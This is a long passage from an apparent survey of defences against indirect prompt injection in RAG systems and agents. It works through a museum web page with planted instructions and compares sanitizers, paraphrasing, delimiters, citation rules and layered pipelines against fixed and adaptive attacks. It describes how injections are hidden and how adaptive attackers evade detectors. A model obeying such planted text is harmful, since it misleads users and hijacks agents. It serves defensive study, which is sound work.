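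Even with the kinds of instruction it handled best, PromptArmor left about half working. Alimaskina and colleagues don't name the model that did the cleaning, but their results suggest that each model cleaned its own input. The keyword filter and the classifier each kept the same share of clean text whichever model wrote the answers, as fixed filters should, while PromptArmor's share varied from 96.8% to 100%. If each model did clean its own input, the smallest one deleted almost nothing, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that small models make poor sanitizers.

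The models in this study were writing training material, so the attack success rates may not carry over to a live assistant. The remaining failures are still informative for RAG, because assistants commonly retrieve FAQ pages.

Long pages make segment-level classification harder. PromptLocate, which also searches text segment by segment, kept attack success at or below 5% on LongBench but raised the average time to an answer on clean text from 9.6 seconds to more than 12 minutes. It also deleted so much legitimate text that the score for matching a summary to a paragraph fell from 100% to 27%. Geng and colleagues blame its detector, DataSentinel, which flagged every clean document in their tests.

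### When a deletion leaves part of the attack

A sanitizer can delete the most suspicious sentences and miss the ones around them. Datta and colleagues had SONAR delete only its seeds, the sentences it found most suspicious. The success rate of attacks that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions rose from 1.4% to 25.5%, evidently because the neighbouring sentences still contained enough of the attack to work.

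Like a chunk boundary, partial deletion can leave a false claim behind. If a sanitizer removes only the words in F that address AI systems, the claim that entry is free remains. A second scan for instructions may let that claim through because it no longer reads like a command.

An attacker can write the false statement without an instruction from the start. Geng and colleagues give the example of a planted sentence that recommends a malicious software package as the best of its kind. PISanitizer can't find this sentence because it contains no instruction. The researchers say such attacks are extremely hard to stop without extra information. For the museum, that information could be the price on another site, so methods that compare passages remain useful after sanitization.

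Planted text can still interfere with the user's task after the instruction is removed. In another test by Geng and colleagues, attackers inserted an instruction together with text for the model to apply it to. PISanitizer reduced attack success from 75% to zero, but the score on the user's task recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 on clean text.

### Instructions that the user needs

PISanitizer looks for any instruction a model would follow, so it can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. When Geng and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 82% to 71%. Of the 13 failures they examined, 11 involved instructions the agent needed, such as instructions in a bill to pay a particular account.

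The near-perfect LongBench results on clean text don't reveal this problem, probably because government reports and news articles contain few commands. If a sanitizer deletes "unplug the machine" from a repair manual and keeps the next step, the answer could be dangerous as well as incomplete.

Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to locate instructions instead of always deleting them. A person could then confirm sensitive actions, such as payments, or a security policy could check them. This suits an agent that pays bills but would be tedious for an assistant that reads recipes.

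PromptArmor may cope better because its model can compare an instruction with the user's task. For example, paying an account named in a bill makes sense if the user asked to pay that bill. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor flagged only 0.6% of AgentDojo's clean tool results. But a relevance check alone wouldn't single out F, which is also closely related to the user's task because a visitor who asks about tickets wants to know the price.

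### A sanitizer that reads the attack

PromptArmor and DataFilter both pass hostile text to a language model, which might follow the instructions in it. Datta and colleagues argue that an attacker could get such a model to leave the injected instruction in, and that an NLI model is safer because it only outputs probabilities. Shi and colleagues reply that a model can be vulnerable when running an agent and still be good at detecting injections. Attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases when GPT-4.1 ran the agent undefended, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.1% of injected tool results when used to detect them.

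An NLI model can't carry out a command, but an attacker can still try to lower the suspicion scores it assigns. PISanitizer's small model is designed to follow instructions, which is safe only because the program uses the model's attention weights and discards the single token it generates.

An operator can limit the damage from an attack on the sanitizer by giving its model no tools or private data. If the model writes out the cleaned text, as DataFilter's does, a program can check that every word of the output appears in the original in the same order. This check doesn't show that the model deleted the right words, but it stops an attacker from using the sanitizer to add new ones.

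## Rewriting and marking the passage

A sanitizer deletes part of a passage and leaves the rest unchanged. A pipeline can instead have a model reword the whole passage to try to remove any embedded instructions. Or it can keep the wording and mark the passage as outside text.

Rewording can break up an exact sequence of tokens, which stops attacks that depend on that sequence. It can also leave out anything not needed to answer the user's question, which stops commands on other subjects. F is an ordinary sentence about the ticket price, so it may well survive both.

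### Changing the tokens but keeping the meaning

Some attacks work only if the model receives particular tokens in a particular order. The strings that Pasquini and colleagues found by automated search are one example.

Paraphrasing uses a second model to reword the passage. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) explains that this can disrupt the trigger sequences some injections rely on. The second model is unlikely to reproduce gibberish, and changing even part of an optimized string may stop it from working.

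Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens. A tokenizer might normally treat "museum" as one token, but a program can make it use smaller pieces, such as "mus" and "eum". The model can still read the word, but a string that an attacker optimized reaches the model as tokens the attacker never tested. The operator needs control of the tokenizer, which a hosted model may not allow. Translating the passage into another language also changes nearly every token.

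These steps do little against a plain command. An accurate paraphrase of F, or an accurate Spanish translation, still contains the instruction for AI systems to say that entry is free.

Rewording a passage after retrieval also doesn't stop the fragments that Chang and colleagues used to get planted text into the top results, because by then the fragments have already affected the ranking. To remove them before retrieval, the operator would have to paraphrase every page before indexing it, and the index would then no longer contain the page's original wording.

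*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on agents that work through a computer's command line. The embedded instructions were in places such as files and program output, not web pages. The study tested five models with 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. The table's figures for paraphrasing and delimiters are derived from the published reductions.

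| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| General safety classifiers (two tested) | 43.8% and 44.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Delimiters around each outside text | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions not to obey outside text | 14.3% |

Across the whole benchmark, attacks on undefended agents succeeded only 19.6% of the time, so the reductions would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Most models were tested with the last three defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

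The attack success rate was higher with paraphrasing on two of the five models, by 2.5 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. Differences this small may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that paraphrasing makes an attacker's clumsy wording sound more like an operator's, since Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result with Gemini 2.0 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They used three automated methods to write instructions that made the model reveal a user's passport number. Paraphrasing the retrieved text was only marginally successful at stopping them. That isn't surprising, since two of the methods wrote ordinary language and the third produced strings of random tokens.

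### Keeping only what the question needs

To write a query-focused summary, a model reads the passage together with the user's question and summarizes only what is relevant to the question. If the user asks about tickets to a museum, the model should leave out a demand for passwords in the web page's section on pottery.

Prompt compression shortens the passage with less rewriting. A program scores each sentence or token by how much it matters to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Operators mainly use it to save tokens, but it should also drop many off-topic commands. However, compressing word by word can change the facts. If the program drops "except" from "closed on Mondays except in August", the assistant will give visitors the wrong opening days.

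F causes trouble because it is on topic. A summarizer could reasonably write:

> The museum lists tickets at 12 euros but says that entry is free.

Both claims come from the page, so the summary is faithful in a sense. But it omits the text addressed to AI systems, which was the only sign that the second claim was an attempt at manipulation. The main model receives that claim as a fact about the museum and may repeat it without having followed any instruction. A detector run on the summary finds no command, so the operator should run it on the original passage.

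The table shows what each step is likely to do, judging from how it works.

| Step | Optimized string | Off-topic command | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | disrupted | kept | kept |
| Paraphrase or translation | disrupted | reworded, still a command | reworded, still a command |
| Query-focused summary | dropped | usually dropped | may become a false fact |
| Prompt compression | often disrupted | usually dropped | probably kept |
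| Extraction into fixed fields | dropped | dropped | may become a false value |

A rewriter that obeys the page can produce other results.

### Neutralizing commands

Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, designed a rewriting method called SIC (Soft Instruction Control) for agents that use tools. It processes each outside text as follows:

1. A program adds a control sentence, which is a harmless order to clean the windows.
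2. A language model rewrites the text to neutralize every instruction in it.
3. If the control sentence is still there, the program assumes that something in the text interfered with the rewriter, and it stops the agent.
4. A model checks the result for remaining instructions, and the program stops the agent if it finds any.
5. Otherwise, the program passes the rewritten text to the agent.

In step 2, the rewriter can replace an instruction with a placeholder, delete it or rephrase it as information. In tests on AgentDojo, all three options reduced the attack success rate to zero, but agents completed the fewest tasks under attack when the rewriter rephrased instructions. Some rephrased sentences still looked like instructions and stopped the agent, while others obscured what the agent had to do. For example, the rewriter could turn "Please pay the amount" into a statement that payment can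 be made, and some models then failed the task.

Rephrasing is also the riskiest choice for the museum's page. *No More, No Less* (2026), which used SIC in its tests, reproduces the rewriter's prompt. The prompt instructs the model to rewrite information that could pass for an instruction as plain information, so F could become "Entry is free". If SIC uses a placeholder instead, it removes the claim along with the command, much as sanitizers that delete text do.

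For their main test, Walter and colleagues used placeholders and a single rewrite. No standard attack succeeded against any of four models. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 55.7% of tasks with SIC and 79.4% with an early version of Prompt Guard, so SIC probably lowered its completion rate by more than 20 percentage points. Walter and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss in completed tasks as minor. Many of SIC's false alarms came from harmless phrases such as "please note that". Under attack, however, GPT-4o completed about 51% of tasks with SIC and at most 42% with any of the other four defences in the comparison.

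SIC did worse against an adaptive attack that was designed with full knowledge of the system and refined each instruction over many attempts. This attack succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% without a defence and 49% with PIGuard, the next-best defence. Many of the successful texts avoided direct commands. Some described a task as already under way, and others imitated a system notice or reported a fault that seemed to need fixing. A rewriter that looks for commands can miss text that only implies an action is expected.

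Stopping the agent also gives attackers a way to disrupt it, since anyone who can post a comment can try to trigger the check. Walter and colleagues do not study this kind of disruption. A RAG system can avoid much of the problem by dropping the flagged passage and answering from the others.

### When the rewriter obeys the page

Like a sanitizer that uses a language model, a rewriter may follow the hostile text it reads. *CommandSans* (2025) argues that prompting another language model isn't enough, because a defence has to recognize instructions to AI without being able to follow them. SIC's control sentence catches an instruction that stops all rewriting but may miss a subtler one that stops only its own rewriting, so SIC also has the check in step 4.

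A compromised paraphraser can do more harm than a compromised sanitizer that only deletes text. It could write a new instruction for the main model, and a simple comparison with the original would not reveal it, because a paraphrase is supposed to contain new words.

As with a sanitizer, the rewriter should have no tools or private data. The operator can also restrict what it returns. *L3M* (2026), which describes a research system for running agents, gives a strict example. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to know whether each report describes a new fault in a particular component. A program gives the report to a separate model, which has no access to the network or the project's files, and asks it that one question. The program then converts the reply into one of three words chosen in advance, so the agent sees only that word and never reads the report.

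The size of this opening can be calculated. A choice between n possible replies carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| What the reader may return | Possible replies | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of three words | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A price from 0 to 999 whole euros | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A 200-character note in letters and spaces | 27²⁰⁰ | 951 bits |

An attacker can't fit a new command into 1.6 bits, but 951 bits are enough for a couple of sentences. Adding a free-text "notes" field to an otherwise strict form therefore removes most of the protection. The limit applies to each call, so an attacker can send more over many calls. *L3M* also notes that the limit holds only if the timing and failures of a call reveal no extra information, and that it is useless if the agent also opens the page itself.

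A RAG system can extract fixed fields, such as a price and a currency, from each page. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends that a model first extract or quote what it needs, and that the final answer draw only on those extracts. It also recommends typed fields, which let a program reject values of the wrong type. If the extractor writes a command in the price field, the program discards it because it isn't a number.

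But zero is a number, so F could lead the extractor to return a price of 0, and the assistant would then tell the visitor that entry is free. To guard against this, the assistant could check another page whenever the price is zero. False values cause the same problem in recruitment. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs which found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many systems extract fields before they score a candidate.

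Fixed fields also limit which questions the system can answer. An operator can easily plan fields for prices and opening hours, but probably won't have one for an unusual question, such as whether visitors may bring a cello.

### Marking the passage as data

Marking leaves the content alone and is meant to make its origin obvious to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, together called spotlighting. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The table shows the effect on one sentence from the museum's page.

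| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | `Tickets cost 12 euros.` |
| Delimiters | `BEGIN-PAGE-K7Q Tickets cost 12 euros. END-PAGE-K7Q` |
| A marker between words | `Tickets^cost^12^euros.` |
| Base64 encoding | `VGlja2V0cyBjb3N0IDEyIGV1cm9zLg==` |

In Barach's program, the delimiters and the accompanying warning add only about 55 tokens per document. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can forge it, so the program deletes any copies before adding its own. An operator can also generate a new random code for the delimiters with every request. A code of five characters, each chosen from 30 symbols, has 30⁵ or about 24 million possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it.

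Markers between words show where every part of the passage came from. If a program inserts them only at spaces, an instruction written without spaces gets none, so Hines and colleagues suggest placing them at random points between tokens. The marker should be a character that the page doesn't need, and the program should delete any copies already in the text.

Encoding disguises the whole passage, and the model has to decode it while answering. With a code such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, an attacker can write apparent nonsense that becomes a readable command when the system encodes it. Hines and colleagues recommend a code such as base64, which doesn't give the attacker this control. Base64 makes the text about a third longer in characters.

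Tests of delimiters, markers between words, and encoding used 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with only a single word. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Markers between words reduced the rate to 3.1% for summarizing the document and 8.0% for answering a question about it. Encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%, respectively.

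Markers didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters and recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and all the documents used variations of one simple attack. An attack also counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer.

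### Newer tests of marking

Marking has worked less well against stronger attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues placed control tokens throughout the retrieved text and told Gemini 2.0 not to trust instructions between the tokens. Like paraphrasing, this helped only marginally, even though the attackers had prepared their instructions against a model with no defence.

An explanation of prompt injection, with examples, did little when placed before the retrieved text. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the text, worked much better. Shi, Lin and colleagues think the position made a large difference, though the wording also differed. They caution that such a warning could block legitimate requests, since users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with somebody they trust.

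Walter and colleagues also tested delimiters on AgentDojo. Delimiters let more attacks through than either SIC or repeating the user's request, but agents also completed more tasks under attack with delimiters than with either of the other defenses.

In the command-line tests by Nguyen and colleagues, delimiters that named the type of source, for example by labeling text as file contents, reduced attack success for all five models. They also reduced task completion by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Explicit instructions not to obey outside text reduced attack success further, but their effect on task completion varied even more. It rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma. Operators should therefore measure both attack success and task completion on the model they use, and test again when that model changes.

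### Reading an instruction without obeying it

A model that doesn't obey an instruction may have read it as part of the page or skipped it. Most attack tests can't distinguish between the two. If an instruction asks for a single word and the word doesn't appear, the defence passes in both cases.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, designed a test that distinguishes whether a model obeys an inserted instruction, treats it as data or ignores it. In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document that contains an inserted question asking which state Stanford University is in. If the answer contains "California", the model obeyed the insertion. If the list includes Stanford, the model correctly treated the insertion as data. If neither appears, the model ignored part of the document.

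They ran 1,168 such examples on 48 combinations of models and defences. The more secure combinations usually lost more content, and none scored well on both security and keeping content.

| Model and defence | Did not obey | Kept the content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
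| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

SecAlign trains the model to resist injections, and DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to the model's input, so the results don't cover delimiters or other plain-text marks. An operator could run the same test on those marks to see, for example, whether an assistant that has learned to distrust marked text leaves "unplug the machine" out of its answers about a repair manual.

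The trade-off between security and keeping content may not be permanent. Training a SecAlign model to prefer treating insertions as data raised the share of content it kept in editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2%, even though the training included no editing tasks. Its security stayed above 99%.

A rewriter that preserves a passage's content can also preserve an instruction hidden in it. For example, a translation model that treats the instruction purely as data will translate it accurately, and the main model then receives the same command in another language. An operator who adds a translation step for security would need the model to omit the instruction, which would normally count as a translation error.

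### Requiring a citation for every sentence

Citation-gated answering checks the answer instead of the passage. In the version Guo and Wei tested, the model has to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence, and the system regenerates any sentence without a citation. This makes an instruction to change the subject or add an advert harder to carry out, because the model has to find a passage to cite for the off-topic text or the advert.

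The rule is most useful against visible commands. Guo and Wei found that, among the types of attack that still got through their defences, citations reduced the success rate of visible commands by 78% compared with no defence. When the user's question resembled the planted task, citations and HTML sanitizing together reduced the success rate by 61%.

About 88% of the tokens in the answers matched the cited passages. The rest may include harmless connecting words, but Guo and Wei note that the rule can miss paraphrases that go beyond the cited text. They also tried having the model critique and rewrite its answer. This lowered attack success by only another 0.6 percentage points, added 70 milliseconds to a typical response and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by 1.1 points.

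A citation doesn't show that the passage supports the sentence. A stricter system could compare the two, for instance with the kind of NLI model that SONAR uses. But if the assistant writes "Entry is free" and cites the museum's page, the sentence may pass even that check, because F contains the claim. The citation still gives the visitor a link to the page, where the price of 12 euros is visible.

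## The steps in combination, and attackers who adapt

No single step stops all six instructions on the museum's page, so an operator has to combine several. Their order matters because one step can remove evidence that a later step needs, or make an instruction readable again after a detector has missed it.

### An order for the steps

The table shows one workable order for a system that indexes pages in advance.

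| Step | When | Effect on the museum's page |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the body of the HTTP response | Indexing | Removes A |
| Render the page and delete comments and hidden elements | Indexing | Removes B and C |
| Convert the HTML to text and clean the characters | Indexing | Removes D and makes E readable |
| Run a detector on the whole page | Indexing | May catch E and F |
| Split the page into chunks and store them | Indexing | Usually leaves E and F whole |
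| Retrieve chunks and add any neighbours or parents | Query | May bring E and F into the prompt |
| Run a detector on the assembled text | Query | Gives a second chance to catch them |
| Mark the passages as outside text | Query | Labels whatever is left |

If the operator strips the tags before looking for hidden elements, C becomes an ordinary sentence. If the detector runs before the character cleaning, it receives only E's broken words. Marking comes last because later changes to the text could damage the marks. A summarizer might drop them, and normalization could turn an imitation delimiter into a real one.

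Slow checks should run during indexing, when no user is waiting. These include rendering pages, scanning them in full and running sanitizers that don't need the user's question, such as PISanitizer. Steps that depend on the question, such as reranking and comparing the retrieved passages, can run only after the user asks it.

### Scanning an old index again

Detectors improve and attackers change their wording, so a page that passed one scan may fail a later one. Barach suggests running his CV program on documents a system has already processed, to estimate how many contained manipulated text. A RAG operator can scan an index the same way and remove what the scan finds.

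His scan takes about 0.34 milliseconds per document, or less than six minutes for a million, but his test documents averaged only 462 characters. If scan time grows in proportion to length, a million pages of 10,000 characters would take about two hours. PISanitizer takes 1.8 seconds per text, so a million texts would take about three weeks on one graphics processor. An operator could therefore rescan every page with a fast detector and use a slow one only on pages that users often retrieve.

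Rescanning works best if the operator has kept the original HTML. A better check for hidden text can't work on an index that contains only plain text, and fetching the page again may return a different version. Setting blocked pages aside instead of deleting them also helps, because the operator can then restore any that a more accurate detector finds harmless.

### A complete pipeline for CVs

Barach's program is a small example of a complete pipeline, and he measured what its parts contribute. It has four stages:

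1. It keeps only the text that a browser would show.
2. It deletes invisible format characters and replaces look-alikes.
3. It replaces phrases typical of instructions with a visible note.
4. It puts the remaining text between delimiters and tells the model that everything inside is data.

A separate scan of the original document produces a risk score, which the operator can use to send a CV to a person for review.

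The test used 104 artificial CVs, of which 72 contained an instruction. Barach delivered the instructions in nine ways, including background-coloured text, comments, zero-width characters and plain visible text. Half of the instructions used well-known phrases, and half used paraphrases that he wrote to get past his own filter. An attack counted as successful if the model obeyed it or if it raised the CV's score by more than 10 points out of 100 or moved the CV into the most favourable class.

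| Stages in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Phrase removal only | 61.1% |
| Markup stripping only | 33.3% |
| Markup stripping, character cleaning and phrase removal | 16.7% |
| Delimiters only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The makeup of the 72 attacks explains the filtering results. Each of the nine delivery methods appeared in eight CVs, four with well-known phrases and four with paraphrases. Three of the methods (zero-width characters, look-alikes and plain visible text) don't depend on markup, so markup stripping alone would leave 24 attacks (33.3%). Character cleaning and phrase removal would then stop the 12 with well-known phrases and miss the 12 paraphrases (16.7% of all attacks). In eight of those 12, cleaning would have repaired the disguised text, but the instruction still wouldn't have matched the phrase list. The same could happen to E on the museum's page.

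The separate scan caught 68 of the 72 attacks because it flags invisible characters and mixed alphabets regardless of what the text means. The four it missed were paraphrases in plain visible text. If the operator held every flagged CV for review, only those four would get through, compared with the 12 that got past the three filters. The scan flagged none of the 32 clean CVs, but with so small a sample, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 9%.

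The 0% result for delimiters is much less informative because Barach's simulated model was bound to ignore anything inside them. He says a real model would respect them only partially.

Barach also describes a "concealment dilemma", in which a job applicant who hides an instruction leaves signs that a scan can find, while one who leaves it visible risks a recruiter noticing it. The dilemma constrains attackers less on the web. An attacker who builds a page for AI systems may not care what human visitors think of it, and readers may never report a strange sentence in an old forum thread.

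### How the protections add up

The earlier estimate of about 10% for Guo and Wei's two cleaning steps together (HTML sanitization and character normalization) uses the better of the two results for each carrier.

| Carrier | No defence | Better of the two steps | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% (sanitized) | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% (sanitized) | 4.6% |
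| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% (sanitized) | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% (sanitized) | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% (normalized) | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 10.1% | 4.7% |

On this estimate, the two cleaning steps lower the average by about 15 percentage points. The rule that every sentence must cite a passage lowers it by another 5 points, about half of what remains after cleaning. The ARIA row supports this estimate. Neither cleaning step had much effect on ARIA labels, yet all the defences together reduced the rate from 9.6% to 5.1%, so nearly all of that drop must have come from the citation rule.

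The 10.1% is an approximation. The true figure could be slightly lower if each step also catches a few attacks that the other misses, or higher if normalization makes some broken instructions readable.

Another way to estimate the steps' combined effect is to multiply their failure rates. On average, sanitization leaves 53% of the successful attacks and normalization leaves 86%. Multiplying these gives 45% of the original 24.9%, or 11.2%. This estimate is slightly too high because the two steps deal with different carriers.

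More often, multiplication makes a combination look safer than it is, because both filters miss the same text. The correct calculation is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose that 80% of embedded instructions use well-known phrases and 20% are ordinary sentences like F. Two detectors each miss 5% of the well-known phrases and 50% of the ordinary sentences, so each misses 14% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the pair misses 0.25% of the well-known phrases and 25% of the ordinary sentences, which is 5.2% overall. Multiplying 14% by 14% would underestimate this at about 2%.

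The result also depends on what attackers write. If they learn that ordinary sentences work better and stop using the well-known phrases, the same two detectors will miss 25%.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most tests in earlier sections used a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker keeps changing the text until it gets past the defence.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including two detectors, a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and delimiters. It used 100 test cases and two agents, based on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on each agent. One trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

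Without any defence, the original attacks had succeeded in 56% of cases against Vicuna and 9% against Llama. The adapted attacks were therefore better at avoiding the defences and also much better at getting Llama to follow the injected instructions. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, which somebody who only publishes a web page wouldn't have.

In a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, ten of them against prompt injection. They chose a suitable attack for each, using automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from its successful attempts) or human testers. The table shows some results for the automated attacks.

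| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor | Detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
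| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to resist injections | 96% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. PIGuard was the most robust of the detectors. As a group, the detectors raised more false alarms than the other defences.

More than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

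These figures don't predict how often an ordinary malicious page will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they allowed the attacker a lot of computing power. They also gave their automated search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't normally see.

Attackers can often get some feedback, though, because anyone can publish a page, ask a public assistant about it and read the answer. Datta and colleagues point out that detectors often don't change and can be queried repeatedly by outsiders. In one of their examples of an adaptive attack, the detector DataSentinel failed every time.

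Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tested an attacker who sees only the system's answers. They trained a small model to write injections, using 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on that dataset and 12 others. Three of the 13 were RAG tasks. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded in 2% to 5% of RAG cases. The trained attacker succeeded in 88% to 97% of these cases with one attempt, and in all of them within ten attempts.

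Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences, including PromptArmor, DataFilter, PIGuard and DataSentinel, on a model with 4 billion parameters. None both resisted the attacker and kept the model useful. The ones that blocked more attacks also blocked a lot of harmless text.

GPT-5-nano, a stronger target, was harder to attack. On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the ten-attempt rate would have been about 94%. It was much lower because in some cases every attempt failed, so assuming independence can also exaggerate what a persistent attacker gains. But training the attacker on more varied tasks raised the two rates to 52% and 75%.

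Instructions like F, which closely resemble the user's own task, are a further problem for RAG. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe them in *PIArena* as a fundamental challenge for current defences, and also found that defences generalize poorly from one task to another.

Guo and Wei's benchmark also includes adapted instructions, but these are a milder test. The adapted instructions raised the attack success rate by about a quarter, both with all defences in place and with none. Guo and Wei leave testing against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work.

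### A simple sanitizer and some flawed benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two filters that they call firewalls. One removes unnecessary private data from what an agent sends to a tool. The other, a sanitizer, is closer to RAG preprocessing. It gives a language model the user's task and a tool's output, and the model rewrites the output without any injected instructions. The table shows the sanitizer's results with GPT-4o on four benchmarks for agents.

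| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sanitizer | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues call this perfect security on all four, which overstates the Agent Security Bench result. They argue that many of the remaining successes there are harmless actions that the benchmark counts as attacks. They also take the results as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found errors in three of them:

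- In AgentDojo, some injected instructions overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so it can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Some scoring rules also reject correct work. After the researchers fixed both problems, an undefended agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack, up from 61%.
- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, even if the agent didn't choose them. Without this, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.
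- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The AgentDojo errors may also affect the results for PromptArmor and SIC in earlier sections. Their attack success rates may still be accurate, but the reported number of tasks completed under attack is probably too low for any defence tested on the original version of AgentDojo.

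The researchers then attacked the sanitizer and PromptArmor in three stages, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. They started with AgentDojo's standard attacks, then used texts that relied on deception instead of obvious commands, and finally had a model revise each attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, the attacks' total success rate was 75.5% against PromptArmor and 30.0% against the sanitizer.

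Most of PromptArmor's failures came in the second stage, before anyone had adapted an attack to its responses. The researchers suggest that the sanitizer did better because it rewrites the text, while PromptArmor has to recognize and locate the injected words. Even so, a defence with a 0% attack success rate on the standard test let through almost a third of the attacks in a harder test.

### The case for several layers

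*The Attacker Moves Second*, written by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports that attacks could get through even when several detectors worked together. It says that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, but still describes them as a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Guo and Wei note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also recommends layered controls, including sanitization.

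This argument is strongest for the attacks found on the open web so far. Google described most of the malicious instructions in its scan as unsophisticated, and the census found thousands that used well-known phrases. A pipeline can remove many of these with little effort, even if a skilled attacker could evade it.

Layers are more useful if they work in different ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that slightly improving one detector's benchmark score usually doesn't make it harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. If a second detector relies on a different signal, the attacker has to write a single text that gets past both. The most useful signals are ones an attacker can't easily change, such as where a passage came from. For the museum, a classifier and a comparison with the ticket price on other sites would make a better pair than two classifiers trained on similar examples.

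Layers may also slow an attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks typed directly into a chatbot to make it reveal protected information. The strongest defences that relied on a model failed after 247 to 277 rounds. That many attempts might give an operator time to notice and block the attacker, but only if somebody is monitoring the system. The operator would not see attempts that an attacker made on a private copy of the same detector.

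In the same study, a filter on the chatbot's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Output filters suit cases where the operator knows what must not appear, such as a password. It would be much harder to write one for the museum, since "Entry is free" is a correct answer about many other museums.

### What the layers cost together

The basic cleaning steps, sanitization and normalization, would together make a typical response less than 4% slower in Guo and Wei's system. About half of that delay came from the model taking longer to write its answer after sanitization, and Guo and Wei don't explain why.

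Other layers, such as TrustRAG and PISanitizer, can double or nearly triple a one-second response time. The sanitizer by Bhagwatkar and colleagues writes out each text again, so the system generated 2.7 times as many tokens as without a defence.

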